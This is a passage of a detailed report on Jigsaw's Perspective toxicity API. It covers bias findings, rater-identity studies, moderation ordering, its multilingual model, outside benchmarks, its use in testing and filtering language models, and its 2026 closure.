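7. Results for each group and for combinations of groups
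8. Ethical considerations
9. Caveats and recommendations

The main demand, in the seventh section, is to report results for each group and for combinations of groups. A single accuracy figure can hide a group for which a model fails, and separate results for women and for black people can still hide a failure for black women. Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against black women because it hired women as secretaries and black people in its factories, but those women were white and those black workers were men.

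One of the paper's two worked examples is a card for Perspective's toxicity model. The card recommends using the model to support human moderators and give feedback to authors, and advises against using it for fully automated moderation or judgements about individuals. The first version's results are low for "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", while the fifth version's results are much more even across the terms. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers need to update the card with every release, and that Perspective's team might have found the bias earlier if cards had been routine.

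The example also shows how much a model card depends on the test behind it. The card reports pinned AUCs on template sentences. The metric is sound for such sentences, but they gave better results than real comments did a few months later. According to the card, the templates cover only "a small set of very specific comments". Mitchell and colleagues also concede that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and recommend outside audits.

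Developers adopted the format widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 model cards and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. It lists Perspective's card among its examples for others to follow.

### Dialect, which identity terms miss

Sap, Card and colleagues objected in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that earlier work, including the 2017 paper, had looked only for bias against explicit mentions of identity. A comment's dialect can also reveal its author's background without naming any group. They studied African-American English, in which some words that outsiders find rude are harmless. Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%.

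Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train hate speech classifiers, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. Raters had labelled tweets in African-American English as offensive or abusive more often than other tweets. When Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the first collection, it wrongly marked 46% of inoffensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. A classifier trained on the second collection wrongly marked tweets as abusive at rates of 26% and 4.5%, respectively.

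Those rates are for their own classifiers, and the evidence on Perspective is weaker. Its toxicity scores correlated with African-American English at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two collections, but at only 0.06 in a random sample of ordinary tweets. A correlation also can't distinguish wrongly flagged tweets from ones that really are toxic. Sap and colleagues assume that no dialect is more toxic than another on average. That is reasonable for ordinary tweets but less safe for the first collection, because it began with a search for hate speech terms.

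Their most important result came from asking raters whether tweets in African-American English could offend anyone. Of the answers, 42.5% were "yes". The figure dropped to 33.1% when the instructions pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1% when they pointed out the author's likely race. This put the labels themselves in doubt. In the case of "gay", the labels had been correct, but there were too few harmless examples. Adding Wikipedia text cannot correct wrong labels. The five metrics would not reveal them either, because calculating them requires assuming that the labels are correct, as Borkan and colleagues acknowledge in *Nuanced Metrics*. If raters wrongly label a friendly greeting toxic and the model does too, the metrics count the model's answer as correct.

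Jigsaw accepted much of the criticism. Its chief operating officer, Dan Keyserling, said that Jigsaw was working with the researchers and that "context really matters" (Vanian, 2019, *Google's Hate Speech Detection A.I. Has a Racial Bias Problem*). He did not say where Jigsaw's raters came from or whether they would learn more about a comment's author. He also cited model cards as a way to mitigate bias, but a card can report only a bias that someone has measured, and Perspective's example card covered only identity terms. In late 2021 Vasserman told VentureBeat that newer models, built on large language models, had "reduced bias", but the article gives no figures for dialect.

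## Perspective API: human judgement, language models and the end of the service

Sap and colleagues had shown that raters judged tweets differently when the instructions mentioned the author's dialect or race. Vasserman and three colleagues at Google then tested whether raters' own identity also affects how they label text.

### Who the raters are

For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues formed three groups of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control group of people who were neither. Each group labelled the same 25,500 news comments from the Civil Comments data, with five of its raters judging each comment. A third of the comments came from a sample about African Americans, a third from one about LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither.

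On average, the groups hardly differed. The odds that a control rater would call a comment toxic were 0.96 times those for an LGBTQ rater, and the gap between control and African American raters was small enough to be due to chance. The groups differed more in rating threats, where the control group's odds were 0.82 times those of LGBTQ raters and 0.71 times those of African American raters.

Disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in these averages. On about 12% of comments, the control group's mean toxicity rating differed from the African American group's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the figure for the LGBTQ group was almost the same. Any two groups of five people will sometimes differ that much, so the 12% does not prove that raters' identity matters. Comments about the two identities made up 71% of the cases of strong disagreement but about half of the cases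 of no disagreement. This is consistent with an effect of raters' identity, though such comments may also be harder for anyone to judge.

The individual comments reveal more, although the researchers chose them from the most extreme cases. One commenter predicted sarcastically that people would call a man who had shot two police officers "mentally ill" and not a terrorist, because he was white. All the control raters found this toxic and none of the African American raters did. Another commenter complained that a news story had left out that "the killer was black and the victims were white". All the African American raters found this toxic and none of the control raters did. Perspective gave the first comment 0.78 and the second 0.38, closer to the control group's ratings both times, as in most of the examples.

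Goyal and colleagues also trained a classifier on each group's labels. On HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors, the classifier trained on LGBTQ raters' labels had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the control group's and 0.66 for Perspective, which had far more training data. Perspective did better on ordinary Civil Comments, scoring 0.97 to the LGBTQ raters' classifier's 0.87. But ordinary raters had supplied the correct answers for that test, which favours a classifier that shares their views. Goyal and colleagues recommend using raters from the groups concerned for comments that mention identities. They leave open what to do when those groups disagree.

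### Which comments a moderator should read

Moderators often start with the comments that have the highest toxicity scores. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, a paper Vasserman co-wrote, tested a different order, in which moderators first read the comments the model is least sure about. For a comment with score p, they measured uncertainty as:

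p × (1 − p)

This is highest, at 0.25, for a score of 0.5, and drops to about 0.05 for a score of 0.95. A moderator who reads a comment with a score of 0.95 will usually just agree with the model, so the reading changes little. The benefit of review follows from a simple formula:

combined accuracy = model's accuracy + share reviewed × share of reviewed comments the model had wrong

As an invented example, suppose a model is right about 92% of comments, and moderators read 10% of all comments and correct every error they find. Combined accuracy rises to 96% if the model was wrong about 40% of the comments they read, but only to 93% if it was wrong about 10%.

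The researchers simulated moderators who read between 0.1% and 20% of comments and never made a mistake. Reviewing uncertain comments first consistently gave better overall results, and on Wikipedia comments the review order mattered more than the choice of model. It also raised the share of reviewed comments that the model had misclassified, in some cases by 30 percentage points or more.

Real moderators would probably gain less, because comments that are hard for a model to classify are often hard for people too. The method also assumes that the site acts on the model's classification of every comment no moderator reads, which is the fully automated moderation that Conversation AI advised against. For sites where only a person may remove a comment, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest trying a mix of high-scoring and uncertain comments.

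Vasserman also studied the targets of abuse. In *You have to prove the threat is real*, Goyal, Park and Vasserman (2022) used a focus group and interviews with 27 female journalists and activists to design a tool that helps people document harassment and share reports of it with their supporters.

### A model without a fixed vocabulary

Perspective's earlier models and their main rivals relied on fixed lists of words or word fragments. Such lists work badly on misspellings, emojis and deliberate disguises such as "1d1ot". Perspective's developers had blamed the high score for the name "Shaniqua" on a gap in the vocabulary. Jigsaw also had separate models for different languages, which led to further errors on comments that mixed two languages.

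*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) described a single multilingual model that reads bytes, the units in which computers store characters. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually three. At each point in the text, the model looks at blocks of one to four bytes, estimates how useful each block is, and blends them in proportion. This lets it learn its own way of grouping characters during training. It then halves the length of the sequence, which makes it fast enough for a public service. Jigsaw and Google Research trained it on web documents and about 4.6 billion comments and messages, then on 38 million labelled examples, most of them in English.

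The larger version of the model had an average AUC of 0.919 over 12 languages. A BERT model that Jigsaw had tailored to online comments reached 0.840, and mT5, a general multilingual model of similar size, reached 0.906. The tailored BERT model was still slightly better in English (0.982 against 0.977), so the gain over it came from other languages. On comments that mixed languages, the new model scored 0.90 and the existing Perspective 0.72, though Perspective did not support all the languages involved. The smaller version also did better than the models it was compared with whenever the researchers disguised letters, for example by writing "4" for "a".

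The new model still did poorly on a test of covert toxicity, such as slights with no rude words. Its AUC was 0.607, little better than guessing. In Korean and Japanese, it also rated harmless sentences containing the word for "homosexual" as more toxic than toxic sentences without it at least half the time, much as Perspective's first English model had done.

Jigsaw launched the model on 9 December 2021 for ten new languages. Lees and colleagues planned to move the existing languages, including English, to it later. At the time of the paper, the new model handled about 15 requests a second, well under 1% of Perspective's total of 500 million a day (about 5,800 a second).

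### What outside tests found

The launch date matters for interpreting two outside tests of Perspective in English. *HateCheck* (2020), whose test sentences Goyal and colleagues later used, tested Perspective in December 2020, a year before the new model. It counted a sentence as flagged if the sentence scored above 0.5 for attacks on identity. Perspective correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful sentences but only 48.2% of the harmless ones.

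Most of Perspective's mistakes were false alarms. It correctly classified only 3.8% of sentences that reject hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", and about 16% of those that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. A site that deletes whatever Perspective flags could therefore remove comments objecting to abuse along with the abuse itself. Perspective also missed some hate, including a third of the sentences with hateful slurs. However, its accuracy was close to 80% for all seven groups in the test, while that of one of the academic models ranged from 35% to 74%. The test sentences were written to expose weaknesses, so these figures don't measure accuracy on real comments.

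In *Critical Perspectives* (2023), Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins looked for harmful remarks that Perspective misses. Their benchmark, SASS, has 250 sentences in ten categories, including blackmail, sarcasm and stereotyping. Perspective gave "Boys are better at math than girls, it's just a fact" a toxicity score of 24.6%. At a threshold of 50%, it found only 5% of the sentences that the researchers considered toxic, while OpenAI's language model GPT-3 found 52% after seeing a few examples. Perspective also flagged all 18 harmless sentences with swear words.

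The 5% is weaker evidence against Perspective than it looks, because the researchers kept most of the harmful sentences only after checking that Perspective scored them below 50%, and they supplied the human ratings themselves. On 1,000 tweets from an independent hate speech test, GPT-3 was only slightly ahead, with an F1 score of 0.52 against Perspective's 0.48. (F1 combines the share of hateful texts a model finds with the share of texts it flags that are hateful.) Piedras and colleagues believed they were testing the new model, but its launch had left English unchanged, so they may have tested an older one.

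### How Perspective came to test language models

By 2021 Jigsaw's engineers had noticed sudden jumps in requests, according to the article excerpted by OODA Loop. AI companies were sending text that their language models had written. Vasserman said some asked to have "millions or billions of pieces of text" scored in a day or a week. A billion texts in one day would have been twice the service's normal traffic.

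The test that made this common came from researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, measured how easily a language model slips into toxic text:

1. They scored sentences from web pages with Perspective and picked 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, 100,000 in all.
2. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt.
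3. They had the language model continue each prompt 25 times, with up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) each time.
4. They scored every continuation with Perspective.
5. For each prompt, they recorded the highest score and whether any continuation had reached 0.5, and then averaged the results over all prompts.

GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the harmless ones. The second figure is high partly because GPT-3 continued each prompt 25 times. If all harmless prompts were equally risky, about 3% of single continuations would have been toxic, which is still a lot for a product with many users.

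Gehman and colleagues also compared ways of making GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, less toxic. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

| Version of GPT-2 | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48% | 88% |
| With a list of banned words | 43% | 81% |
| With further training on non-toxic text | 23% | 59% |
| Steered by a toxicity classifier while writing | 17% | 49% |

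Banning words did little to reduce toxicity, because a sentence can be toxic without containing any of them. Steering worked best, but each continuation took 14 seconds instead of 0.2, so the researchers could test it on only a tenth of the prompts.

Perspective was less reliable on text generated by a language model. The researchers themselves rated 100 texts by people and 100 by GPT-2. Their ratings correlated with Perspective's scores at 0.83 for the human texts but only 0.65 for GPT-2's. Developers adopted the test anyway. Google used a version of it on a large model described in *GLaM* (2021), and Vasserman told Tech Brew that it had become the standard way to measure toxicity in language models, with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among its users.

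### Filtering the training data

Developers also used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data. In *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 29 papers that used it this way and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. In the experiment with GPT-2, further training on non-toxic text halved the number of harmless prompts that led to toxic continuations, which suggests that filtering works.

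In the Tech Brew interview, Vasserman warned that developers can easily remove too much toxic text from a model's training data. People often harass others over their identity, so removing toxic text also removes much of what a model could learn about those identities. The model may then be unable to discuss them, or may treat a word like "gay" as toxic in itself.

Even a perfect filter would remove a larger share of the comments that mention homosexual people than of comments overall. In the Civil Comments data, 28% of comments that mention homosexual people are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. A filter that also flags harmless sentences with the word "gay" would remove still more discussion of homosexual people.

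Hartmann and colleagues add that a developer who uses the same tool to filter and to test cannot see what the filter has wrongly removed. For example, a model that never mentions gay people could do very well on a toxicity test. The argument is sound, but they acknowledge that they have not measured the size of the effect.

### Vasserman's views on AI in 2023

Vasserman discussed her views on AI most fully in public in two interviews in the summer of 2023. In June she told Tech Brew that toxicity was "by no means solved" but that the industry had made a lot of progress and was doing "a solid job" of applying known techniques to the new models. As evidence, she said that people were no longer worrying about models that produce racial slurs unprompted.

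She was more doubtful about accuracy. She said Jigsaw had no model that could recognise accurate information, and added, "I don't believe that's possible." The team had instead begun early work on identifying good comments, so that sites could display them more prominently. This doesn't require judging accuracy, since readers can find a comment thoughtful without knowing whether it is correct.

She worried most about what trolls and people who spread misinformation would do with language models. Machine-written comments were already appearing under news articles. She did not want sites to ban them all, because someone writing in a second language may have good reason to use a language model. Perspective could not have identified machine-written comments anyway, since its scores do not depend on who or what wrote a comment.

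Fast Company published a more critical article on 31 July 2023. According to the summary by tedlistens, Vasserman said in it, "Our goal is really around humans talking to humans," so using Perspective to police AI was something "to be a little bit careful about". She expected that the field would always be "far from having it fully solved". A former Jigsaw employee, unnamed in the summary, feared that safeguards for language models were becoming "just lip service" for publicity. The summary includes no example to support this criticism, which is aimed at AI developers at least as much as at Jigsaw. In Fast Company's *Google's Jigsaw was trying to fight toxic speech with AI* (2023), Srijan Kumar, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said it is "not straightforward" to use such classifiers without amplifying their errors.

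### The closure

Jigsaw told users by e-mail that it would close Perspective. A developer quoted the message on 8 January 2026 in qixils (2026), *Add Perspective API*, a proposed entry for a list of discontinued Google products. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it is closing the service because advances in AI have left "less demand for a standalone tool" and because its mission has moved on to other problems. Jigsaw stopped accepting new users and requests for higher quotas in February 2026. The service runs until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another tool.

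The first reason is plausible. GPT-3 could already match Perspective on hate speech in tweets when given a few examples, and a site can have a language model apply the site's own rules instead of accepting Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. But a language model usually costs money to run, and Perspective was free.

Researchers who used Perspective as a measuring instrument have a different problem. Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it, mainly object that Jigsaw retrained the models without version numbers or a full record of changes, so scores from different years are not comparable. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that when researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only about 200 went the other way, roughly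 halving the number of toxic prompts. A developer who compared a new language model's score with an older model's published score could therefore have seen an improvement that came entirely from changes to Perspective. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used set of tests.

Moderators needed Perspective to change as people invented new insults, but researchers, who used it as a measuring instrument, needed it to stay the same. Jigsaw could have served both by keeping old versions available under fixed version numbers. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat the old measurements.

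Hartmann and colleagues also dispute Gehman and colleagues' reading of a score as the probability that a text is toxic. Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, but toxic comments are much rarer in real discussions. By a rough calculation, if 8% of a site's comments are toxic, a score of 0.7 on such a scale would mean a probability of only about 17%. This doesn't matter to moderators who only sort comments by score, but a researcher who reports how much of a debate is toxic could be badly wrong.

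Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented partly because Jigsaw published so much about them, and they warn against concluding that it was worse than tools nobody can inspect. They also find the replacements unsatisfactory. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's contests and so inherited Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service can also change without notice.

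To preserve a fixed point of comparison, they have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models for each language and its instructions to raters. In its closure notice, published before that request, Jigsaw did not offer to release either.
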